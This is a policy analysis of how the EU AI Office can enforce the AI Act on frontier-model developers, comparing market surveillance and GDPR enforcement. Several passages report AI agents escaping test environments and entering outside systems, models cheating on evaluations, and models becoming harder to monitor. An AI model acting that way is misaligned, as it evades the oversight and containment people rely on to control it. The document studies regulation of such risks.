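The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is their volume. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, developers would send the AI Office thousands of trivial reports, and its staff could miss the important ones. Developers might also test less, since each test could lead to another report. Arnold and Llerena answer that companies could report routine cases periodically in aggregated form, and could start with a brief notice when a full report would interfere with containing the problem. They also want minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company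 can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

A workable rule could require developers to report individually each case in which an agent enters or changes a system outside the developer's own without permission, or tries to. Failures that stay inside the test environment would go into a quarterly total. Engineers can usually tell from network logs whether an agent reached an outside system, without first deciding whether it was deceptive or out of control. The rule would cover the Hugging Face, wiki and Anthropic incidents, and the RubyGems incident if the researchers' account is right. It would not help when the developer keeps poor logs or doesn't read them, so it would also need the brief's rules on preserving data.

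Legislators would have to amend Article 3(49) to make such a duty binding on every provider. A revised Code could introduce it sooner for the companies that sign.

OpenAI has voluntarily taken some steps in this direction. On 16 September 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misaligned behaviour. It also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had seen in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

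The framework is about the model's behaviour, so it can cover a case that has caused no damage, which the Act's definition can't. But it is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to investigate and publish, can change the criteria at any time, and has no obligation to the AI Office under it. Two days after OpenAI published the framework, Euractiv reported that the AI Office still had no formal report on RubyGems.

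## How market surveillance and the GDPR have worked in practice

If a developer doesn't report an incident, the AI Office has to find out about it some other way. EU authorities have long had the same problem with physical products, and since 2018 with personal data. In both fields, most companies assess their own compliance, and officials check it afterwards.

### More parcels, thinner checks

The EU has around 1,000 market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025). The median member state carried out 102 product investigations per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, according to the Commission's *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2026). At that rate, a country of ten million people carries out about a thousand investigations a year, across products ranging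 from ladders to phone chargers. One investigation can cover a product sold in thousands of copies, so the number of investigations doesn't show what share of goods officials have examined. The Commission nevertheless calls the performance "still insufficient".

Customs figures are easier to compare with the size of the market. Ashton gives them for 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 rate is calculated from totals in Il Sole 24 Ore's *At the border*.

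| Year | Parcels worth up to 150 euros | Customs checks per million imported items |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.4 billion | 203 |
| 2023 | 2.4 billion | 124 |
| 2024 | 4.6 billion | 82 |
| 2025 | 5.9 billion | about 65 |

Customs officers made 387,588 checks in 2025, up from roughly 300,000 in 2022, while the number of imported items quadrupled. They stopped fewer than ten items per million in 2025, down from 13 in 2024, which the European Commission's *Stronger customs controls and cooperation* (2025) reports. Even if only one import in a hundred (10,000 per million) broke the rules, customs would have caught fewer than one in a thousand of them.

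Casolari, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement*, found that market surveillance authorities' resources had stayed flat or risen only slightly while their workload grew dramatically. The researchers could not quantify the shortfall. The five countries they studied have 178 of these authorities in total, and only a small minority answered their questions.

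By 2022, 23 product laws followed the New Legislative Framework, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022). That evaluation doesn't settle how well market surveillance works, because the Commission had already reviewed the market surveillance rules separately, and since 2021 they have applied in a new form, as Regulation 2019/1020. A full evaluation of that regulation is due by 31 December 2026, but Ashton notes that the Commission planned to propose replacing the regulation before the evaluation was finished.

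### Sellers nobody can reach

Online shopping has also made it harder for officials to find someone responsible for a product, because a seller outside the EU can post a toy straight to a customer without going through a shop or importer in the EU. Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020 therefore allows many kinds of product to be sold only if a company in the EU answers to the authorities for them. That company can be the manufacturer, an importer, an appointed representative or a firm that stores and dispatches the goods.

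In 2023, authorities from 11 countries tested how well this worked for 215 online offers from outside the EU. They first asked the sellers to name the responsible company, and 43 per cent did. They then wrote to the companies named, and 34 per cent of those requests produced a confirmation. Overall, 31 of the 215 offers (14 per cent) complied.

Compliance looked much better in the checks that national authorities reported for 2022: the company's name was missing in 7 per cent and the contact details were wrong in another 5 per cent. Online selling explains part of the difference. The depth of the checks may explain another part, because a routine check normally just confirms that the product carries a name, whereas the 2023 test checked whether the named company accepted the job.

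Half of the authorities that the Commission's consultants surveyed had seen no change in product safety or compliance since Article 4 took effect. Most of the others had no opinion.

Dangerous products sometimes return to online marketplaces after being removed. In a 2025 check of these marketplaces, officials found 16 offers of products that authorities had already reported as dangerous. In six cases, a product reappeared after a large marketplace had removed it. The Commission now has software that searches the web for such products and generates takedown requests.

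In September 2026 the Commission was preparing a law that would make marketplaces liable, charge a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Two large industry associations, BusinessEurope and Orgalim, support an EU-level authority, provided national authorities keep some of their work.

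### Why the failure rates differ so much

The share of products that fail a check depends heavily on which products officials choose and what they check.

| Check | What officials examined | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities' checks, 2022 | Products the authorities selected | 9% |
| Online listings, 2026 | Safety information for childcare and gym products | 42% |
| Customs operation, 2025 | Toys and small electronic devices | 55% |
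| Laboratory tests in that operation | Items tested in the laboratory | 84% dangerous |

*EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of nearly 1,700 listings on 35 marketplaces lacked details such as a contact in the EU. Missing details of this kind do not make a product unsafe. *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* (Agence Europe) reports that a customs operation covered about 20,000 items and concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon.

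None of these percentages describes the whole market. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 products in a market come from sellers with a bad record, and half of those products are unsafe. The other 900 come from ordinary sellers, and 2 per cent of them (18) are unsafe. The true rate is 6.8 per cent (68 in 1,000). An authority that can make 100 checks sensibly makes 90 of them on products from the suspicious sellers and 10 on the rest. It will find about 45 unsafe products and report a failure rate of 45 per cent.

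If an authority gets better at picking suspicious products, a larger share of the products it checks will fail, even though the market hasn't changed. The European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard treats the high share of failures as a sign that authorities are aiming their checks well. It also warns that some countries probably under-reported their investigations in the early years, which makes the growth in investigations since then look larger than it was.

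The EU's Safety Gate system recorded 4,671 alerts about dangerous products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. Products may have become more dangerous, or officials may have become better at finding and reporting dangerous ones. To measure how common dangerous products are, authorities would have to use some of their limited checks on randomly chosen products, most of which would turn out to be safe.

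The checks do show that some products with the CE marking break EU rules. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Products sold on the European market* (2017) counted an average of 800 notifications of such products a year. It blamed companies' weak incentives to police themselves and rules too complex to follow easily. It also found that some countries supervise less strictly than others and that companies can choose where in the EU to sell. The last problem is worse under the GDPR, because a company can choose its regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters.

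### The one-stop shop and Ireland

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data across several EU countries deals with one regulator instead of nearly thirty. This *lead authority* is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment. It investigates and writes a draft decision, and the other authorities concerned can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

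Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission supervises much of the internet for the whole EU. It has about 175 staff, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). By January 2025 it had imposed €3.5 billion of the €5.88 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025).

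GDPR fines in Europe had passed a total of 7.1 billion euros by January 2026, according to the next edition of the survey, reported in Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. Authorities imposed about 1.2 billion euros in each of 2024 and 2025. A few large cases account for much of this. In 2025, for example, an Irish fine of 530 million euros against TikTok made up almost half of that year's total.

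Only 1.3 per cent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to European Data Protection Board data cited by PPC Land. Many cases are small complaints that an authority can settle by getting a company to answer a letter or delete a record, so the figure is not as bad as it sounds. Portugal's record is harder to defend. In 2025 its authority opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines, totalling 47,000 euros. The authority partly blames a procedure that still requires companies to file paper originals.

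Authorities have also collected much less in fines than they have imposed. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines, which would be about 20 million of 3.5 billion euros. Noyb is not a neutral source, because it has brought many of the complaints against large technology companies and is a fierce critic of the Irish regulator. Billions of euros in fines are under appeal, so the low figure is partly due to slow courts, and companies may still have to pay.

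### Complaints filed on the same day

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints against Google and three services owned by Meta (then Facebook). It made much the same argument in each complaint, that users' consent wasn't free because they had to accept the company's use of their data or go without the service.

The Google complaint went to the French authority, the CNIL. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the CNIL found that the Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so the one-stop shop did not apply. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google 50 million euros, then the largest GDPR fine. Google appealed, and in June 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the fine. The case took 25 months from complaint to final judgment.

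The complaints against Meta went to the Irish regulator, which produced a draft decision on Facebook more than three years later, in October 2021. The draft accepted Meta's claim that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users, and proposed a fine of at most 36 million euros. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator. The following month, the Irish regulator announced fines of 390 million euros for Facebook and Instagram together.

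The dispute continued because the Board had also told the Irish regulator to investigate how Meta handled sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The regulator challenged that instruction in the EU's General Court and lost in January 2025, six years and eight months after the original complaint.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Ireland, which had to consult the other authorities while France did not. But consultation doesn't explain the first three years, when the Irish regulator was still preparing its own draft.

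EU legislators have responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, the procedural rules for cross-border cases that Marcelin mentions. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 12 to 15 months to finish an investigation and submit its draft, with up to 12 more months in the most complex cases. Under the 27-month maximum, the Facebook draft would have been ready in August 2020 instead of October 2021. The regulation does not set deadlines for the courts, where much of the delay now arises.

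### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an office in the EU, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR and any national data protection authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy.

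Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training a model on that data, and did not check users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. By 28 April OpenAI had done enough for ChatGPT to return. It had:

- published an explanation of the personal data it used for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
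- given people in Europe a form for objecting to that use;
- let people ask it to delete false statements about them, although it said it could not yet correct such statements;
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

The Garante obtained these changes within 39 days of the leak. Its attempt to punish OpenAI for the original violations took much longer. It formally accused the company in January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and made it public on 20 December. It ordered OpenAI to pay 15 million euros and run a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

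The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not been open with them about this, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, check users' ages and carry out an information campaign the regulator had ordered in 2023. The fine was the first under the GDPR for generative AI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) noted.

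By then OpenAI's regulator was the Irish Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI sent their files to the Irish authority, but the Garante continued its own investigation.

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court's full reasoning, published on 28 May, shows that it examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was about jurisdiction, and did not rule on the substance of the Garante's decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an early commentary, incorrectly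 described the annulment as overturning that substance.

The Garante had argued that Italy could still punish the violations because they ended before the Irish subsidiary became OpenAI's European establishment. The court replied that it would then have to examine what OpenAI had done, and when, just to decide which authority could investigate. It relied instead on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a case passes to a company's new lead authority if the change happens before an authority has adopted a final decision. The Garante adopted its decision almost nine months after the change.

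The court did not find that OpenAI had set up the subsidiary to escape the Italian case. Companies need a European office for many reasons, and Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) stresses that the allegations concerned ChatGPT's early days. But the ruling shows any company under investigation how it could change its regulator. It also leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained ChatGPT, which the Irish regulator may now choose to pursue.

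The Garante's emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, while its fine resulted in three years of proceedings and no payment. The order worked quickly because it interrupted the service. OpenAI could appeal against a fine and keep operating, but it lost users each day ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

### In defence of the GDPR

A law can work without many fines if companies change what they do to avoid them. OpenAI's changes in April 2023 are one example, and Meta's after the 2023 decision are another. Meta stopped relying on its contract with users as the basis for personalised advertising, and by the end of that year it was asking Europeans either to consent or to pay for a version without advertisements. Users did not have that choice in 2018, though regulators have challenged it too.

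Some of the GDPR's critics also provide evidence that companies respond to it. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised European companies' data costs by about 20 per cent compared with those of American companies. Companies that ignored the law would not have such costs, but the figure doesn't show how much of the money went on better protection and how much on paperwork.

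The fines are no longer small either. The TikTok decision concerned transfers of Europeans' data to China, and TechCentral.ie's *European GDPR fines totalled approximately €1.2bn in 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major decision on such transfers. An authority with 175 staff that regulates the world's largest companies will be slow even if it works well. Critics of the Irish regulator answer that a lack of resources doesn't explain its choices. Its draft decision on Facebook accepted the company's main legal argument, and it went to court to avoid an investigation that the Board had told it to carry out.

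The critics have the stronger case on large cross-border complaints, where delays are well documented. The defenders are more convincing when they say companies changed their practices, although the clearest examples are changes outsiders can see, such as a new form or on-screen choice. It is much harder to tell whether a company has also changed how it handles data internally.

### What carries over to frontier models

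The AI Act avoids the problem that decided the Italian case. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so a developer can't change its regulator by opening an office in Dublin. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as a structural advantage over the GDPR, whose 27 national systems have slowed enforcement and applied the law unevenly. But complaints about personal data used to train a model still fall under the GDPR and go through its one-stop shop.

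Central enforcement also removes a safeguard that exists under the GDPR. When the Irish regulator proposed to accept Meta's argument, other authorities could object and the Board could overrule the regulator. Member states have no comparable way to overrule the AI Office if it accepts a weak risk assessment. The Act's scientific panel can alert the Office to a risk, but the Commission makes the decision.

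The shortage of checks need not extend to frontier models. Customs officers face billions of parcels from a great many sellers, but only a few companies make frontier models, so the AI Office could in principle examine every model instead of estimating the state of the market from a skewed sample. Models that anyone can download are the exception, because copies can reappear on other sites after the original is removed, just as dangerous products returned to marketplaces.

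Court delays like those under the GDPR will probably also affect enforcement against AI developers. A developer can challenge the Commission's fines before the EU's courts, and the General Court took two years to rule on the Irish regulator's challenge. In two years, a developer could replace the model several times. An order restricting the model while the case continues would matter more than the fine, as it did in Italy.

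The AI Office will also depend on the companies' own records because, unlike a toy inspector, it can't buy everything it needs to examine. Christoph notes that the Office can't judge whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information about its model's capabilities and training.

The check of 215 online offers suggests that the AI Office should verify the information in a Model Report. Officials who accepted the name on a product found few problems, but those who wrote to the named companies could not confirm most of the names. The PIP case also showed that access to records is of little use unless someone checks them against other evidence. For a Model Report, the AI Office could ask the outside evaluators directly what they tested and found, or rerun a few of the developer's tests.

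The Garante's speed in the ChatGPT case is also limited evidence because of what the regulator was looking for. It looked for a data leak, unlawful training, poor information and missing age checks, because those are the harms that data protection law covers. Users had already seen the leak, and the other faults were largely visible from the website and privacy policy. The Garante had no reason to test whether ChatGPT could help someone attack a computer network.

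Complaints work well for harms like these because the people affected can notice and report them. A dangerous capability may affect nobody until someone uses it, and users have little to report when a model deceives its testers. Data protection authorities often wait for an outsider to bring them a case, but for these risks the AI Office would have to request records and run tests before there is any sign of harm.

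## What the EU AI Office can do, and what it has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand records from a developer, test its models, order changes, take a model off the market and fine the developer. By early December it had publicly used only the power to demand records, although formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may be close.

### From an alert to a recall

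The powers formally belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the model rules. Christoph describes the powers as a sequence of escalating steps. To see how they would work, suppose a company has released a model, and outside researchers find that it can break into hospital networks, an ability missing from its Model Report.

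The case might start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office to a model's systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if every member takes part, and must set out the facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Office to use its other powers but doesn't oblige it to, and the Office can also act without one. No alert has become public so far.

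Next, the Office would use Article 91 to ask for the company's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. In this case it would want the raw results of the hacking tests, including the token budgets. If that information isn't enough, the Office can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules for such an evaluation. The Commission adopts a decision stating what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. Officials can have every level of access that the company's own staff have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal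 what they are testing, which makes it harder for the company to train the model on their questions. This is far more access than outside evaluators usually get under the Code of Practice.

If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Office may open a *structured dialogue* with the company before ordering anything. The company might offer to add filters and restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted users. Under Article 93, the Commission can make such commitments binding and close the matter. It can reopen the matter if the company breaks its commitments, if the company supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change considerably.

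If the company makes no acceptable offer, the Commission can order it to comply with its duties or to reduce the risk. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so the Office must first test the model or have someone else test it. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under product law, including a chance to respond before a decision unless the matter is too urgent.

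In urgent cases, the implementing act lets the Commission block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must provisionally find that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. This power is the closest equivalent to the emergency order that Italy's data protection authority used to get ChatGPT changed within weeks. It may be open to challenge because the Act itself doesn't mention interim measures against models. A company could argue that the Commission used procedural rules to give itself a new power. The Commission could answer that it already has the power to restrict models and is only using it sooner.

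All of these market orders control only whether customers can get a model. A recall can't retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If the Commission had withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face intrusion, European customers would have lost access to it, but the unreleased model that took part could have kept running inside OpenAI. An order to reduce risks might apply to that model, but only if the Act covers in-house use.

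### What a fine could cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the highest possible fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or 15 million euros if that is more. For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the ceiling is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

which is about eleven days' turnover. The figure of 15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below 500 million. Using the preceding year favours companies that are growing fast. If this one had a turnover of 20 billion the year before, the ceiling for a fine this year would be 600 million.

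Article 101 applies the same 3 per cent ceiling on fines to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, disobeying an order, and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph instead gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros for refusing information or access to a model. That figure matches Article 99(5), which covers misleading answers about AI *systems*, and may come from there.

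The difference matters because a lower maximum would reward concealment. Suppose the hospital-hacking results would prove a breach worth a fine of 1.2 billion euros. If the fine for hiding them were capped at 400 million, the company would have a financial reason to hide them. Under the actual text, the fine for hiding them can be as large as the fine for the breach.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act, and anything it does in the investigation interrupts that period.

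Whether a fine deters the company depends on how likely the company thinks it is to have to pay. Suppose it can earn an extra 500 million euros by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. The maximum fine of 1.2 billion euros would deter it only if it put the chance of paying above 500/1,200, or about 42 per cent. Losing access to the EU market would cost it more, and sooner. If a quarter of its turnover came from the EU, a ban would cost it about 27 million euros a day in sales, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days.

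### Why officials can't inspect a developer's offices

In the PIP breast implant case, an unannounced visit would probably have exposed the fraud. The European Union's 2026 amendment gives the AI Office the power to make such visits, but only when it supervises AI systems. The Office's powers over systems and over models now differ in several ways:

| Power | AI systems the Office supervises | General-purpose models |
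|---|---|---|
| Enter premises, copy records and question staff there | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Order a company to preserve documents | Yes | Not expressly |
| Get access to the technology itself | Yes | Yes, including parameters and hosting infrastructure |
| Impose daily penalties until a company complies | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover | Not expressly |
| Recover the cost of enforcement from a company that broke the rules | Yes | Not expressly |

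For the company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the daily penalty could reach about 5.5 million euros. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose one on a model provider.

The closest officials can come to inspecting a model is getting access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They could then check whether the version on sale is the one the evaluators tested. They would not see any emails in which managers discussed leaving a bad result out of the Model Report, and the company would know they were coming because the decision must set a deadline for access.

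The AI Office may be able to gather evidence about models indirectly, by inspecting the providers of AI systems built on them. ChatGPT is an AI system built on its provider's own model, so the AI Office supervises it and could inspect OpenAI's European premises over, say, the labelling of AI-generated content. The amendment lets officials use what they find only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which presumably includes enforcing the rules for models. OpenAI would surely object if the labelling looked like a pretext. Inspectors could enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their work on new models in the United States.

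### What the Office has done so far

For a year before August 2026, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed risk assessments with developers and suggested improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office will continue or even intensify them. The Office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

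The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. The Commission approached more than 30 companies, with one set of questions on safety and another on copyright and transparency. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office "very cooperative" until then.

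Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the safety questions concern external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Those are sensible places to start, given how the Hugging Face intrusion happened.

On 11 September, after the wiki and RubyGems episodes became public, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which is basic information for any recall.

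dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel held a special meeting the same day on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases an investigation and reported that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the Office found insufficient.

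*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question matters beyond any single incident because some of the evidence in Model Reports is weaker if a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to.

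Most recently, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research.

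Under the implementing act, the Commission can request information and evaluate models without opening proceedings. Opening them is the formal step towards a possible fine, and would show other developers that the Office is prepared to impose one.

### Did the companies have to answer?

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendment's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to reply to a simple request, but any information it provides must be correct. A request made *by decision* is binding, and the Office can enforce it with daily penalties. The company can challenge the decision in court.

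For models the position is less clear. Article 91 doesn't separate simple requests from decisions, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request". A company that ignored the August letter could argue from the letter's title that an answer was voluntary, and the Commission could cite Article 101 to argue that it was mandatory. No company has publicly tested this, and most would probably rather answer than be the first to do so.

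Public accounts of the October requests don't make clear which form they took. If the replies are incomplete, the Office's safest course is to repeat the questions in a formal decision that sets a deadline and names the possible fine. That would take a few weeks, but it would remove an argument that could take a court much longer to resolve.

### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, estimates that supervising general-purpose models alone will require at least 160 people by 2030, as Christoph reports.

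The two existing teams have 72 people between them. If all the new posts went to supervising models, the total would be 110, still 50 short of that estimate. But some of the new staff will have to work on the AI systems that the 2026 amendment placed under the Office. The amendment promises the Office "adequate resources" but gives no number and leaves the decision to the annual budget. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

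These numbers are less alarming if the Office concentrates on the few companies at the frontier. If there are six of them, a safety team of 38 has about six people for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommends this focus. Touzet suggests starting with cyber risks but warns against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning.

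The Office may find it harder to get experts than staff posts. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can hire outside experts, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The implementing act narrows the choice further, because the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. Many of the people who know frontier models best have had such a contract, since developers are their main source of access. The act doesn't ban these experts outright, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for skill.

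The Next Web reports that before August 2026 the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. They could not require access at the time. The Commission has been able to order it since August, but has not announced doing so.

### How outsiders can reach the Office

The AI Office is small and depends on outside reports to decide what to investigate. Mätzler lists three new channels for such reports: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model).

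Downstream providers have the strongest legal position, because Article 89 gives them a right to complain that a model's provider has broken the Act. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case. They may also be the first to notice when an update makes a model ignore restrictions or take actions nobody asked for. But they rely on the model's provider for their product, so they may hesitate to complain about a company that can raise their prices or cut off their access.

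Whistleblowers can tell officials what to ask for. This matters more under the model rules than it would if officials could search a developer's offices, because officials have to specify what they want in an information request. An official who doesn't know that a damaging test exists is unlikely to ask for it specifically. The Office has not published how many reports it has received through any of the channels.

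### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies the Office supervises are American, so any large fine would become a trade issue. Soares reports that when the EU announced a fine of 890 million euros for Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

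Such threats give the Commission a reason to prefer information requests to fines, because they attract less attention. But it announced the Google fine despite months of criticism from Washington, so the pressure doesn't rule out penalties. The American government also weakened any objection in principle to taking models off the market when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

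Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, officials in Brussels hope this makes a global agreement on AI more likely, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as an opportunity that will take time. An agreement could make European enforcement less contentious, but the Commission might delay a fine to protect the negotiations.

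### How the Digital Services Act started

The Commission was recently in a similar position with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission itself enforces these duties, which began to apply in August 2023. It opened proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. As Christoph points out, none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but they showed platforms that the Commission would use its powers. The Commission issued its first fine, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025.

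If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as fast as it did with X, despite having a smaller team. A fine that took as long as X's would arrive around the end of 2028, when few people would still be using the AI models concerned. The platforms' basic designs, by contrast, changed little during the two-year X case.

### Dialogue or early penalties

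The Office has good reasons to talk to companies before penalising them. Nobody has settled how much risk is acceptable or how much testing is enough, so a company fined for inadequate risk assessment could plausibly argue that it couldn't have known the standard. If the Commission lost such a case, or one about the research exemption, the ruling could weaken the Act for years. Talks can change a company's behaviour within weeks, and binding commitments can then hold it to those changes without a trial. Engineers will also explain a failure more candidly to officials who aren't preparing a case against their company.

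However, the Office had already been in talks with companies for a year when agents escaped from their test environments in 2026. The talks may have prevented worse incidents, but outsiders can't tell, because the Office doesn't publish what it asks for or what companies agree to. Even Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that he learned about the Hugging Face intrusion "from a corporate blog", although a Commission official said OpenAI had told the Commission before the news became public.

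Soares reports that Touzet argues the Office's conduct in its first few months will shape how companies treat the rules long afterwards. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA urged EU leaders to back the full range of powers, up to market removal and fines. Uuk reports that they also asked in their letter for the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their computing use and test results. That request may be more important than the one for fines, because a regulator that can't check a developer's claims will have trouble proving a breach.

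The AI Office could be strict from the start about duties where breaches are easy to prove, with fines if necessary, while using dialogue and binding commitments for the harder judgements about risk. Records can mostly settle whether a company answered a question fully, notified a model on time or gave officials the access they ordered, but experts disagree about whether its tests for loss of control were good enough. Article 101 supports this approach by setting the same maximum fine for both kinds of breach.

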